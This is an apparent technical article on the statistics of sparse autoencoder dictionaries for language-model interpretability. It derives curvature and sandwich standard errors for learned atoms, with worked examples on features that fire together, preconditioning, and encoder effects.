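None of these conditions requires the model to be correct. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) develops the theory for a likelihood that may be wrong, and credits Huber with very general conditions under which the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit. When the model is correct, $G$ and $H$ are equal for the negative log-likelihood, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in a book review. The sandwich then reduces to the inverse Fisher information divided by $n$.

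White also warns that the estimator's limit may not be the parameter of interest. In the "animal" and "dog" example, the merged dictionary reconstructs every input exactly, so its standard errors would be zero even if the network's features were $a$ and $b$.

### Dictionary learning as a regression

The calculation becomes simple if we treat the codes as known. This is also a standard step in training: *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) describes the conventional approach to sparse coding as fixing the codes while updating the dictionary. Coordinate $i$ of an activation is then

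$$x_i = \sum_j D_{ij} z_j + \epsilon_i,$$

an ordinary linear regression of $x_i$ on the coefficients. There are $d$ such regressions, one for each row of $D$, and they all have the same predictors.

Let $L(D) = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}\|x - Dz\|_2^2$ and $M = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$. The gradient is $DM - \mathbb{E}[xz^\top]$. If $M$ is nonsingular, the gradient is zero only at $D^* = \mathbb{E}[xz^\top]M^{-1}$, and for any change $\Delta$ in the dictionary,

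$$L(D^* + \Delta) = L(D^*) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|\Delta z\|_2^2 = L(D^*) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta M \Delta^\top).$$

Each row of $D$ therefore has Hessian $M$. When we stack the columns of $D$ into one long vector, the full Hessian is

$$H = M \otimes I_d,$$

where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ means that block $(j,l)$ of $H$ is the number $M_{jl}$ times the $d \times d$ identity. Leaving out the factor $\tfrac12$, as in the loss given earlier, doubles $H$. Because the loss is exactly quadratic, a nonsingular $M$ rules out distant rivals as well as near ones, provided they use the same codes.

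Now suppose that the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate and independent of the code. The gradient of the log density with respect to $D$ is $(x - Dz)z^\top/\sigma^2$. The residual $x - Dz$ has covariance $\sigma^2 I_d$ whatever the code, so averaging the outer product of this gradient with itself gives

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, M \otimes I_d.$$

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao et al., 2026) derives both matrices for its own SAE and calls the second a complete-data Fisher matrix because it treats the codes as observed. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato et al., 2025) proves that, with a fixed encoder, the trace of this matrix's diagonal block for feature $j$ is $(d/\sigma^2)\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$. The paper uses the mean squared coefficient to choose which features to suppress when removing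 knowledge from a model. This quantity is an incomplete measure of how well the data determine an atom because it ignores the other features that fire on the same inputs.

The inverse of $M$ takes those features into account. Regress $z_j$ on all the other coefficients, without an intercept, and let $R_j^2$ be the share of $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$ that they predict. The unpredicted part has mean square $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2](1 - R_j^2)$. By the formula for the inverse of a partitioned matrix, this is exactly $1/(M^{-1})_{jj}$. The variance of each coordinate of atom $j$ is therefore about

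$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D_{ij}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,(1 - R_j^2)}.$$

The factor $n\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$ measures how often and how strongly the feature fires. If the feature's coefficient is always 1 when it fires, this factor is the number of inputs on which it fires. Statisticians call $1/(1 - R_j^2)$ the variance inflation factor. It is 1 when the other coefficients cannot predict $z_j$ and grows without limit as they come to predict it perfectly.

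### Two features that usually fire together

Let two features have coefficient 1 whenever they fire. Each fires on 1% of inputs, and they fire together on 0.9%. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.010 & 0.009 \\ 0.009 & 0.010 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.019, for the direction in which both atoms move the same way, and 0.001, for the one in which they move opposite ways, so the condition number is 19. The uncentred $R^2$ is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the variance inflation factor is $1/0.19 \approx 5.3$.

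The data determine the sum of the two atoms well and their difference poorly. Each coordinate of $d_1 + d_2$ has variance $105\,\sigma^2/n$, compared with $2000\,\sigma^2/n$ for $d_1 - d_2$. Out of 10,000 inputs, 90 contain both features and 20 contain exactly one. The 90 joint inputs provide a lot of information about the sum, but only the other 20 help to estimate the difference.

Suppose the noise in each activation has mean squared length 4, so it is typically twice as long as one feature's contribution. With 10,000 inputs, the expected squared error of each estimated atom is $526 \times 4/10{,}000 = 0.21$, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.91 with the population atom. If the features never fired together, the squared error would be 0.04 and the cosine about 0.98. A million inputs would raise the cosine of 0.91 to about 0.999. The features in this example are therefore identifiable,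 but they need about five times as many inputs as features that never fire together to reach the same accuracy.

The following table varies the share of inputs on which both features fire and keeps each feature's firing rate at 1%.

| Both fire on | Inputs per million with feature 1 alone | Condition number | Variance inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (chance) | 9,900 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 3 | 1.3 |
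| 0.9% | 1,000 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 0.99% | 100 | 199 | 50 |
| 1% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The last row is the case of two features that always fire together in a fixed proportion, where $M$ is singular.

Most SAEs also have a decoder offset, which we can include by appending an entry to the code that is always 1. In the example, this changes the inflation factor only from 5.3 to 5.2, because both features are rare.

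The condition number is harder to interpret than the inflation factor because it depends on firing rates and coefficient scale as well as overlap. If two features with unit coefficients never fire together, and one fires on 10% of inputs and the other on 0.001%, their inflation factor is 1. Their condition number is 10,000, only because one feature is much rarer than the other. Dividing each entry of $M$ by $\sqrt{M_{jj}M_{ll}}$ removes the effects of rate and scale, so the condition number of the resulting matrix measures only overlap.

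If a feature never fires, its row and column in $M$ are zero, and the loss is flat in all $d$ directions of its atom. In a synthetic test with 768 dimensions, Vafaii and colleagues found that about 8,090 of one SAE's 16,384 features did not fire on any of a million held-out examples. The fixed-code Hessian on that sample therefore has more than six million zero eigenvalues.

A low condition number is much weaker evidence. $M$ does not depend on the atoms, so two atoms with a cosine of 0.99 get the same standard errors as two orthogonal ones. In the rotation example with codes spread evenly around a circle, $M$ is a multiple of the identity and its condition number is 1, yet every rotation of the dictionary fits equally well if the codes change with it. The calculation excludes these alternatives because it holds the codes fixed. Refitting the codes can only lower the curvature, so good conditioning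 with fixed codes is necessary but not sufficient for the data to determine the dictionary well.

### Slow learning and missing information

The same matrix governs the speed of training. Under gradient descent with small steps and fixed codes, the dictionary follows

$$\dot D = -\eta\,(D - D^*)M,$$

where $\eta$ sets the learning rate. The error along an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. For a feature that fires alone with coefficient 1, $\lambda$ is its firing rate, so a feature that fires on one input in 10,000 takes 1,000 times as long to learn as one that fires on one in ten. In the two-feature example, the error in the difference of the atoms takes 19 times as long to shrink as the error in their sum.

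Vafaii and colleagues propose to remove this difference with the natural gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, a step known as Fisher preconditioning. Their SAE, called BeFOND, has no encoder and finds each code by repeated updates. Its features are either on or off, and the code holds the estimated probability that each is on. Their Theorem 4.2 holds these probabilities fixed for one batch of data. It also assumes that the second-moment matrix in the Fisher information equals the one in the Hessian. The inverse then cancels $M$, leaving

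$$\dot D = -\eta\,(D - D^*),$$

so every error shrinks at the same rate. Under the ordinary gradient, the slowest direction takes at least as many times longer than the fastest as the ratio of the highest firing rate to the lowest. If the firing rate of the $i$-th most common of $m$ features is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, that ratio is $m^\alpha$. For $m = 16{,}384$ and $\alpha = 1$, the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long.

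Most SAEs are trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This only partly reduces the ill-conditioning. Vafaii and colleagues show that, for independent features with known codes and with Adam's rescaling frozen at its expected value, the condition number is still at least $m^{\alpha/2}$, or 128 in the same example.

The assumption of equal matrices may not hold in BeFOND, because the Hessian uses the probabilities inferred from the inputs, while the Fisher matrix uses the model's prior. If the two matrices differ by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ in every direction, the slowest error still shrinks at $1 - \varepsilon$ times the ideal rate. However, a fixed prior with independent features contains no information about which features fire together. In the two-feature example, such a prior would put $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ off the diagonal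 instead of 0.009, and preconditioning would reduce the ratio of learning speeds only from 19 to 18.6. Preconditioning would then correct for the features' rarity but leave the effect of their overlap almost unchanged. BeFOND's implementation updates its reference distribution during inference, so it may do better than this calculation suggests.

A preconditioner built from the codes does include overlap. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) applies one to the decoder of a TopK SAE, using $(M + \varepsilon I)^{-1}$ with $M$ computed on each batch. The small damping constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the inverse finite. On data with planted features, preconditioning raised the average cosine between matched atoms and planted features from 0.167 to 0.480, and it improved for all three seeds. This is a large gain from changing only the decoder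 update, but a cosine of 0.48 is still far from recovery.

In the synthetic test with 16,384 features, BeFOND scored 0.95 out of 1 at detecting the rarest quarter of the true features. BatchTopK, a TopK SAE that applies its limit to a whole batch instead of each input, scored 0.30. Each method received about 200 million samples from the same source. Since BeFOND found those features, the samples contained enough information about them, so BatchTopK's low score must come from its training or design. Changes to the training recipe, including a rule that keeps rarely used features active, raised BatchTopK's score to 0.59. Similar changes raised the Matryoshka SAE's score from about 0.41 to 0.85, though only one seed of each modified recipe was available.

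It is less certain how much of BeFOND's advantage comes from preconditioning. Vafaii and colleagues found that the version with natural gradients in both inference and learning did better after 1,000 updates than both Euclidean variants, which use ordinary gradients, did after 100,000. But they tuned each version separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preconditioning. The codes also change throughout training, whereas the theorem holds them fixed.

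Preconditioning changes the path to the minimum but not the minimum itself, so it adds no information about the atoms and leaves the variance formula for the estimated atom the same. For example, if two features with unit coefficients never fire together and have firing rates of one in 10 and one in 10,000, a sample of a million inputs contains 100,000 examples of the common feature and 100 of the rare one. With ideal preconditioning, the estimates of both atoms converge equally fast, but the standard error is still $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ times as large for the rare atom as for the common one.

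Dividing the gradient by $p_j$ can make training noisier. At the minimum, if feature $j$ has coefficient 1, the average gradient over a batch of $B$ inputs has variance $\sigma^2 p_j/B$ in each coordinate of atom $j$. The division raises this variance to $\sigma^2/(p_j B)$, so the rarest features get the noisiest updates. Training then needs smaller steps or more averaging to settle.

Training longer on the same sample helps tell the two problems apart. An atom that keeps moving while the loss falls has not converged. If it stops moving, but a run on a new sample puts it somewhere else, the first sample did not contain enough information about it. The test assumes that both runs reach the same minimum, which is guaranteed with fixed codes but not in real training.

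### A sandwich for a trained dictionary

No published work appears to report a sandwich covariance for a trained SAE, although the calculation is straightforward when the codes are held fixed. The studies above compute the components of this covariance, but they use them to speed up training or select features, not to estimate standard errors for the atoms.

For input $i$, let $r_i = x_i - Dz_i$ be the residual. The gradient is $-r_i z_i^\top$, which is non-zero only in the columns of features that fire. Substituting it into the expansion for the error gives

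$$\hat D - D^* \approx \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n r_i (M^{-1}z_i)^\top.$$

The covariance of atom $j$ follows in three steps:

1. Compute the code and residual of every input, and average $z_iz_i^\top$ to estimate $M$.
2. Solve $Mu_j = e_j$, where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The weight of input $i$ in the estimate of atom $j$ is then $w_{ij} = u_j^\top z_i$.
3. Add up the weighted outer products of the residuals,

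$$V_j = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n w_{ij}^2\, r_i r_i^\top.$$

The diagonal of $V_j$ is the heteroscedasticity-robust variance used in regression. Course material from Estima, an econometrics software company, derives this variance from per-observation gradients in the same way.

The formula $\sigma^2/(n\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2](1 - R_j^2))$ assumes equal noise on every input, so for an SAE it could differ greatly from the sandwich, which doesn't make that assumption. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of inputs, never with any other feature, and the residual variance is 4 on those inputs and 1 on the rest. The pooled variance is 1.03, so the simple formula understates the variance of the atom by a factor of 3.9. The sandwich gives the correct value because it gives zero weight to inputs on which the feature does not fire. It also allows for residuals that point mainly in a few directions, as they would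 if the dictionary had missed a feature.

Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so a naive sandwich estimator understates the variance. Estima recommends a correction for serially correlated gradients. For text, a natural alternative is to sum the terms $w_{ij}r_i$ within each document before taking outer products. If a feature fires ten times in each of 100 documents, with the same residual each time within a document, the sample has only 100 independent examples, and the correct variance is ten times the naive one.

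Atoms also have unit length, so each can move only at right angles to itself. The simplest way to include this is to fit the regression without the constraint and then rescale each atom to length 1. To first order, the covariance becomes

$$\frac{P_j V_j P_j}{\|\hat d_j\|_2^2}, \qquad P_j = I_d - \frac{\hat d_j\hat d_j^\top}{\|\hat d_j\|_2^2},$$

where $P_j$ removes the component along the atom. In 768 dimensions this removes one direction out of 768 and usually changes little.

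The Hessian needs one more correction when an SAE is trained under the unit-norm constraint, because the gradient along the atom need not be zero. An $\ell_1$ penalty makes coefficients too small, and longer atoms would compensate if the constraint allowed them. Suppose a feature fires alone with true coefficient 1 and learned coefficient 0.9. When the atom turns by a small angle $\phi$, the loss on that input is a constant minus $0.9\cos\phi$, so its curvature at $\phi = 0$ is 0.9. The fixed-code Hessian gives $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the nonzero gradient along the atom adds the other 0.09.

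Constraints lower the best achievable variance. In *The Cramér-Rao Bound for Sparse Estimation*, Ben-Haim and Eldar (2009) attribute this to a larger class of permitted estimators, because the bound no longer restricts an estimator's bias in every direction. Added information does not by itself explain the reduction, since the classical bound at a given parameter value already applies to estimators designed for that value.

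The unit-length convention also matters for the Hessian when the codes can change too. Without a fixed scale, the joint Hessian of a ReLU encoder and its decoder can be singular for a reason unrelated to the data. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) studied linear autoencoders with fewer code dimensions than inputs in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*. They found that training with random batches gradually enlarges the decoder weights, which raises the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian while the reconstruction stays the same. Condition numbers from two SAEs are therefore comparable only if both SAEs follow the same scale convention.

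### Size and approximation

A dictionary with $m = 4096$ and $d = 768$ has about 3.1 million entries, so its full Hessian has about $10^{13}$ and would take 40 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The Kronecker structure makes this unnecessary, because everything above needs only the $m \times m$ matrix $M$:

| Features $m$ | Size of $M$ at four bytes per entry |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 67 megabytes |
| 16,384 | 1.1 gigabytes |
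| 131,072 | 69 gigabytes |
| 524,288 | 1.1 terabytes |

Building $M$ takes little compute when codes are sparse, since an input with 40 active features changes at most 1,600 entries. The number of operations needed to invert it grows as $m^3$. At 4,096 features, computing the exact inverse is routine, so there is no reason to approximate it. Somewhere above 100,000 features, memory becomes the main obstacle.

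The approximation that needs the least computation keeps only the diagonal of $M$, which amounts to setting every $R_j^2$ to zero. In the two-feature example, this makes the standard errors too small by a factor of $\sqrt{5.3} \approx 2.3$. A better approximation groups features that often fire together into blocks and ignores overlap between blocks. Under the equal-noise formula, it never overstates the variance, because regressing $z_j$ on only the features in its block cannot give a higher $R_j^2$ than regressing it on all of them. If a feature's inflation factor is large within its block, its full inflation factor is therefore at least as large, but a small one may only mean that the relevant feature is in another block.

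Iterative solvers avoid both the blocks and the storage. The conjugate gradient method can solve $Mu_j = e_j$ using only products of $M$ with a vector, and each product is an average of $z_i(z_i^\top v)$ over the inputs. The number of iterations grows roughly with the square root of the condition number, so rescaling rare features first helps.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* uses a different shortcut for training. A batch of $B$ codes gives a matrix of rank at most $B$, so the Woodbury identity makes it possible to invert a $B \times B$ matrix instead of the damped $m \times m$ one. The result agreed with the explicit inverse to within $7 \times 10^{-13}$. But damping is a problem for standard errors, because it adds curvature that the data do not provide. In the two-feature example, damping with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ doubles the smaller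 eigenvalue and halves the equal-noise variance of $d_1 - d_2$. If the two features always fired together, this variance would be infinite, but damping would make it finite.

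## Curvature on the inputs where a feature fires

As in the rotation example, the fixed-code Hessian can have a condition number of 1 even when the data don't determine the atoms' directions. The same happens with any two features of equal strength that always fire together with independent, mean-zero coefficients. Suppose two such features fire on 1% of inputs, with orthogonal atoms and coefficients whose mean square is 1 when they fire. Turning one atom towards the other by a small angle $\phi$ raises the loss by about $0.005\,\phi^2$ if we keep the old codes, but doesn't raise it if we refit them.

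The problem doesn't depend on negative coefficients. Consider two populations:

- Each feature fires on 1% of inputs with coefficient 1, and they fire together on 0.5%.
- The features fire only together, on 0.5% of inputs, and their coefficients are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1.

Both give

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.010 & 0.005 \\ 0.005 & 0.010 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a condition number of 3 and an inflation factor of 1.3. In the first population, each feature fires alone on 5,000 inputs per million, which determines its direction. In the second, neither ever fires alone, and the atoms can move apart in their plane at no cost. No calculation that uses only $M$ can distinguish the two populations.

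### The cost of a move when the codes can follow

Variable projection gives the missing correction. It applies to models that are linear in some of their parameters once the others are fixed. For a dictionary, the codes are the linear parameters. The method solves for the linear parameters by least squares and substitutes the solution into the loss, which leaves a loss that depends only on the remaining parameters. *A Generalized Variable Projection Algorithm for Least Squares Problems* (2024) credits the method to Golub and Pereyra (1973). *A Saddle Point Remedy* (2025) names Wiberg's 1976 algorithm for principal component analysis with missing data as an early use in matrix factorisation.

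The formula below is derived from variable projection and is not a published theorem about SAEs. It assumes that the support of each input stays fixed and the dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly.

1. Let $x = Dz$ with support $S$, and move the dictionary to $D' = D + \Delta$. Then $x = D'z - \Delta z$.
2. Keep $S$ and refit the coefficients by least squares. The atoms of $D'$ in $S$ can reproduce $D'z$ completely, along with any part of $\Delta z$ that lies in their span.
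3. The remaining error is the part of $\Delta z$ outside that span. For a small $\Delta$, the span is almost the same as for $D$, provided that the atoms in $S$ are linearly independent.

Let $P_S$ be the projection onto the span of the atoms that fire on the input. To second order, the loss rises by

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|(I - P_S)\,\Delta z\|_2^2,$$

compared with $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|\Delta z\|_2^2$ for fixed codes. If only atom $j$ moves, its block of the Hessian is

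$$H_{jj} = p_j\;\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^2\,(I - P_S)\,\big|\,j \text{ fires}\big].$$

Only inputs on which feature $j$ fires contribute to the curvature for its atom $d_j$. Each of these inputs constrains $d_j$ only in directions where the other features firing on that input cannot compensate for a change. The curvature along $d_j$ is always zero, because $d_j$ is one of the atoms in $S$ and refitting can undo any change in its length. *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach, 2012) removes this scale direction by requiring atoms to have unit length.

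The correction is small when averaged over all directions. With 768 dimensions and 40 independent atoms firing on each input, $I - P_S$ keeps 728 directions, so the trace of $H_{jj}$ is 95% of its fixed-code value. The loss of curvature is concentrated in the few directions towards atoms that often fire with atom $j$, so a summary over the whole atom will not reveal it.

### Three features and two supports

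Let atoms 1, 2 and 3 be orthogonal. Features 1 and 2 fire together on 0.9% of inputs, features 1 and 3 on 0.1%, and nothing else involves them. Let $z_1$ have mean square 1 on both supports. For a move of atom 1 alone, the curvature is:

| Direction of the move | Supports that resist it | Codes refitted | Codes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards atom 2 | {1, 3} | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Towards atom 3 | {1, 2} | 0.009 | 0.010 |
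| Orthogonal to all three atoms | Both | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Along atom 1 | None | 0 | 0.010 |

When features 1 and 2 fire together, turning atom 1 towards atom 2 does not increase the reconstruction error, because the coefficient of feature 2 can compensate. The error increases only on inputs where feature 1 fires with feature 3 instead. Out of a million inputs, 10,000 contain feature 1, but only 1,000 of these help to separate it from feature 2. A feature is therefore hardest to separate from the one it fires with most often.

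Features 2 and 3 are less well determined, because each fires only with feature 1. The curvature of atoms 2 and 3 towards atom 1 is exactly zero. This is the ambiguity of a child feature that never fires without its parent, a pattern that also violates the singleton intersection property. That property depends only on whether the supports ever separate two features, while the curvature measures how often and how strongly they do.

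The value of 0.001 for atom 1 is still too optimistic, because it holds atom 3 in place. Suppose the coefficients of features 1 and 3 both equal 1 whenever these two fire together. Move the atoms in opposite directions:

$$d_1' = d_1 + \varepsilon d_2, \qquad d_3' = d_3 - \varepsilon d_2.$$

On the inputs with features 1 and 3, the activation is $d_1 + d_3 = d_1' + d_3'$, so the reconstruction remains exact. On the inputs with features 1 and 2,

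$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = z_1 d_1' + (z_2 - \varepsilon z_1)\,d_2,$$

which is also exact. A ReLU encoder can produce these codes for small positive $\varepsilon$, if $z_2$ always exceeds $\varepsilon z_1$, by subtracting $\varepsilon$ times its first row from its second. (Rescaling the atoms to unit length changes nothing else.) The supports separate feature 1 from feature 2, yet the curvature for this joint move is zero.

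Variation in the coefficients removes the ambiguity. If atom 3 moves by $-c\,\varepsilon d_2$ instead, the cost is

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.001 \times \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z_1 - c z_3)^2 \,\big|\, 1 \text{ and } 3 \text{ fire}\big].$$

This can be zero only if the ratio of $z_1$ to $z_3$ is constant. If they are independent and exponentially distributed, the best choice of $c$ removes a quarter of the curvature, leaving 0.00075. This is the same variance inflation factor calculation as before, but restricted to inputs with this one support.

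Nelson and colleagues need similar conditions to prove that two well-trained SAEs have nearly the same dictionary. They select $k$ codes with the same support whose matrix has a determinant bounded away from zero, so the coefficients cannot all stay in nearly fixed proportions. They also assume that each trained code is the least-squares solution on its support, which is what the refitting step above computes.

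### How much random supports would help

The three-feature example is deliberately unfavourable. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, analyse the opposite case, in which every set of $k$ features is equally likely to fire and the non-zero coefficients are uncorrelated, with random signs. Without the penalty terms, their formula for the expected cost is the refitted cost above. They also prove a lower bound on it. For a total distance $r = \|\Delta\|_F$ of up to 0.15, and with the penalty set to zero, the loss rises by at least

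$$\tfrac18\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2]\,\frac{k}{m}\,r^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2]$ is the mean square of a non-zero coefficient. The fixed-code formula gives the same expression with $\tfrac12$ in place of $\tfrac18$. Under random supports, refitting the codes can therefore remove at most three quarters of the curvature in any direction.

The bound requires every set of $k$ atoms to be well conditioned, and $k$ to be at most $m/\big(16(\|D\|_2 + 1)^2\big)$, where $\|D\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the dictionary. With 4,096 unit-length atoms in 768 dimensions, $\|D\|_2$ is at least 2.3, which limits $k$ to 23. An SAE with $k = 40$ is not far above this limit. The assumption of random supports is much less realistic than the limit on $k$, because some real features tend to fire together.

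### A feature that fires alone

A feature with no companions keeps all its curvature at right angles to its atom. But when the activations are noisy, not knowing the feature's coefficients still reduces the information about the atom somewhat. Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015) prove in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning* that the data alone contain no more information about the dictionary than the data together with the codes, or with only the supports, because a learner could ignore the extra information.

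Their lower bounds on the squared error of any learning method depend on what they give the method. If they give it the codes, the bound is proportional to $1/\mathrm{SNR}$, where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the expected squared length of $Dz$ divided by that of the noise. If they give it only the supports, and the non-zero coefficients are Gaussian, the bound at low SNR is proportional to $1/\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The constants make this second bound uninformative for typical SAEs. In 768 dimensions, it exceeds the first only when the SNR is below about 0.000016.

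Jung and colleagues also work out the case of a single atom, which is more useful here. Let the coefficient be Gaussian with mean square $\rho$ times the noise variance in one coordinate. With known coefficients, the best achievable variance of the atom in each direction is $1/(n\rho)$. The full Gaussian calculation with unknown coefficients gives

$$\frac{1}{n\rho}\left(1 + \frac1\rho\right),$$

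which for weak signals approaches the $1/(n\rho^2)$ that Jung and colleagues report. If the noise has mean squared length 4 in 768 dimensions, as in the earlier example, and the coefficient has mean square 1, then $\rho = 192$ and the variance rises by only 0.5%. At $\rho = 0.1$ it is 11 times as large. For features well above the noise, companions are thus a more serious problem than unknown coefficients.

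### Which features fire together in practice

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* measures how features depend on one another in GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The method predicts each feature's coefficient from those of the others, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, and compares the remaining links with a null baseline. The resulting graphs are sparse and stable under resampling, and many of their neighbourhoods link features with related meanings.

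Given the graph structure, we can plausibly examine features in small groups instead of all at once. Neither cosines between atoms nor raw correlations explain the graphs well, so we cannot find the other features in a group by looking for similar atoms, and a table of pairwise correlations may miss dependence within larger groups. Part of the structure also differs between the study's two text collections, ordinary web text and biology questions, so a feature in the same dictionary might have high curvature on one dataset and almost none on another.

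Some features fire on nearly every input. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls features "dense" if they fire on more than 10% of tokens. If a dense feature fires independently of the others and its atom is orthogonal to theirs, every other atom loses curvature in the direction of the dense feature's atom. The loss is half if the dense feature fires on half of all inputs, and 90% if it fires on 90% of them.

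A concept that occupies a plane instead of a line causes a problem that is harder to fix. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the months form a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral-7B. Of 77 SAE features selected because they respond to the names of months, the 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the total activity. If the ring lay exactly in a plane, and at least two atoms from that plane fired on every month, then none of those atoms would have any curvature within the plane. More text about months would not help, because the activations do not contain the missing information.

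### Computing the curvature for a trained SAE

The full Hessian has a row for every entry of the dictionary, but we can look for weak directions with much smaller matrices.

1. Count the inputs on which each feature fires, and set aside features with too few. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, use a cutoff of roughly one input in a thousand.
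2. For each remaining feature, compute the mean of $z_j^2$ over the inputs on which it fires. Multiplied by $p_j$, this is the fixed-code curvature.
3. For each pair, add up $z_j^2$ over the inputs on which $j$ fires without $l$, and divide by the sum over all inputs on which $j$ fires. When the atoms are nearly orthogonal, this is approximately the share of its curvature that atom $j$ keeps in the direction of atom $l$. In the three-feature example, atom 1 keeps 10% towards atom 2 and 90% towards atom 3.
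4. Group each feature with its most frequent companions. For every pair $j, l$ in the group, average $z_j z_l (I - P_S)$ over the inputs, and arrange these blocks in one matrix. Consider only moves within the span of the group's atoms.
5. Divide each block by $\sqrt{M_{jj}M_{ll}}$ to remove differences in firing rate and strength. Remove the scale direction of every atom, and find the smallest eigenvalue.

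A group of 20 features has $20 \times 19 = 380$ directions left, so the last step takes little time. The smallest eigenvalue is at most 1, and a value near zero means that some combination of moves within the group barely increases the objective. Because step 4 considers only some of the possible moves, a low value is strong evidence of a weak direction under the assumptions of the derivation, but a high value does not rule out one involving features outside the group.

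The table in step 3 takes as little compute to build as $M$, but it cannot replace step 4. It is computed with all other atoms held fixed, so it cannot detect joint moves like that of atoms 1 and 3.

The required sample size depends on how often the rarest informative event occurs. Jung and colleagues cite the coupon-collector result that seeing each of $m$ features at least once takes a number of inputs proportional to $(\log m)/p$ if each fires with probability $p$. For curvature, the sample must also include, for each of a feature's companions, inputs where the feature fires without that companion. In the three-feature example, feature 1 fires on one input in 100, but it fires without feature 2 on only one input in 1,000.

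### The encoder decides what counts as firing

These calculations condition on feature $j$ firing, and in a trained SAE the learned encoder selects those inputs. For a strong feature, the encoder's threshold often has little effect on the curvature. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of inputs with an exponentially distributed coefficient of mean 1, and the encoder misses every coefficient below 1. The measured firing rate is only 0.37%, but the mean square of the coefficients on those inputs rises from 2 to 5. Their product, which determines the curvature, falls only from 0.020 to 0.018.

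False firings can distort the measured curvature more. Suppose the true feature is present on 0.1% of inputs with coefficient 1, and noise along its atom has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the encoder fires whenever the projection exceeds 0.5, noise alone triggers it on about 2.3% of inputs, more than 20 times the number of true cases. These false firings have smaller coefficients, but together they add 0.008 to the measured curvature, compared with 0.001 from the true cases. An atom could therefore seem well determined mainly because the encoder responds to noise.

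The encoder also affects the list of companions. A TopK encoder drops feature $j$ when enough other features have larger coefficients, so $j$ can seem to fire separately from strong features that actually accompany it. The merged atoms for "animal" and "dog" also keep their full curvature. Conditioning on firing uses only the inputs where a feature fires, so it cannot detect inputs where the feature should have fired but did not.

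Comparing codes raises the same selection problem. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, correlates the codes of two models over all inputs, including those where either code is zero. Dropping those inputs would hide cases where a feature fires for only one model. If features from two runs match well when both fire, we should also report how often only one fires.

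### Supports, residuals and signs

The derivation keeps every support fixed, but a TopK SAE can exchange or add features when the dictionary moves. Suppose an activation is $x = v$, with a single feature firing on it, in an SAE that allows two. Let $w$ be another atom, orthogonal to $v$, and turn $v$ slightly away from it, to $v' = \cos\varepsilon\,v - \sin\varepsilon\,w$. Then

$$v = \frac{1}{\cos\varepsilon}\,v' + \tan\varepsilon\; w,$$

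so two features with positive coefficients reconstruct the activation exactly. With the old support, the turn has full curvature. Once $w$ may join the support, it costs nothing.

For ideal codes, allowing new supports can only reduce how much a move raises the loss, so the fixed-support curvature is an upper bound. Gribonval and colleagues limit how the supports can change by assuming nearly orthogonal atoms, bounded noise and a minimum size for non-zero coefficients. Their loss also has an $\ell_1$ penalty, which a TopK SAE lacks.

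A real encoder can have the opposite effect. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that, for the $\ell_1$ loss, using the best code for every input gives a lower bound on the loss of any SAE with the same decoder. After the dictionary changes, a one-pass encoder may fail to find the refitted codes, and the training loss would then rise even though the data allow the change. The refitted curvature describes what the data determine about the dictionary, and it can differ from the curvature of the SAE's own training loss.

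Residuals are never zero in practice. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained left 12–33% of the variance unexplained after they excluded one dominant direction. With a residual $r$, and with codes that are least-squares solutions on their supports, the curvature for turning atom $j$ in a direction $u$ at right angles to every active atom becomes

$$p_j\;\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^2 - (r^\top u)^2 \,\big|\, j \text{ fires}\big].$$

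The subtraction arises because turning the atom towards $u$ lets it account for part of the residual. Evenly spread noise with mean squared length 4 in 768 dimensions subtracts only 0.005 from a coefficient term of 1, but a missed feature with coefficient 0.8 that is present on half of the inputs where $j$ fires subtracts 0.32 in its own direction. A further term appears when the move is not at right angles to the active atoms. *Variable Projection Algorithms* (2024) develops a separate method for problems with large residuals, which suggests that the zero-residual formula may be unreliable when reconstruction is poor.

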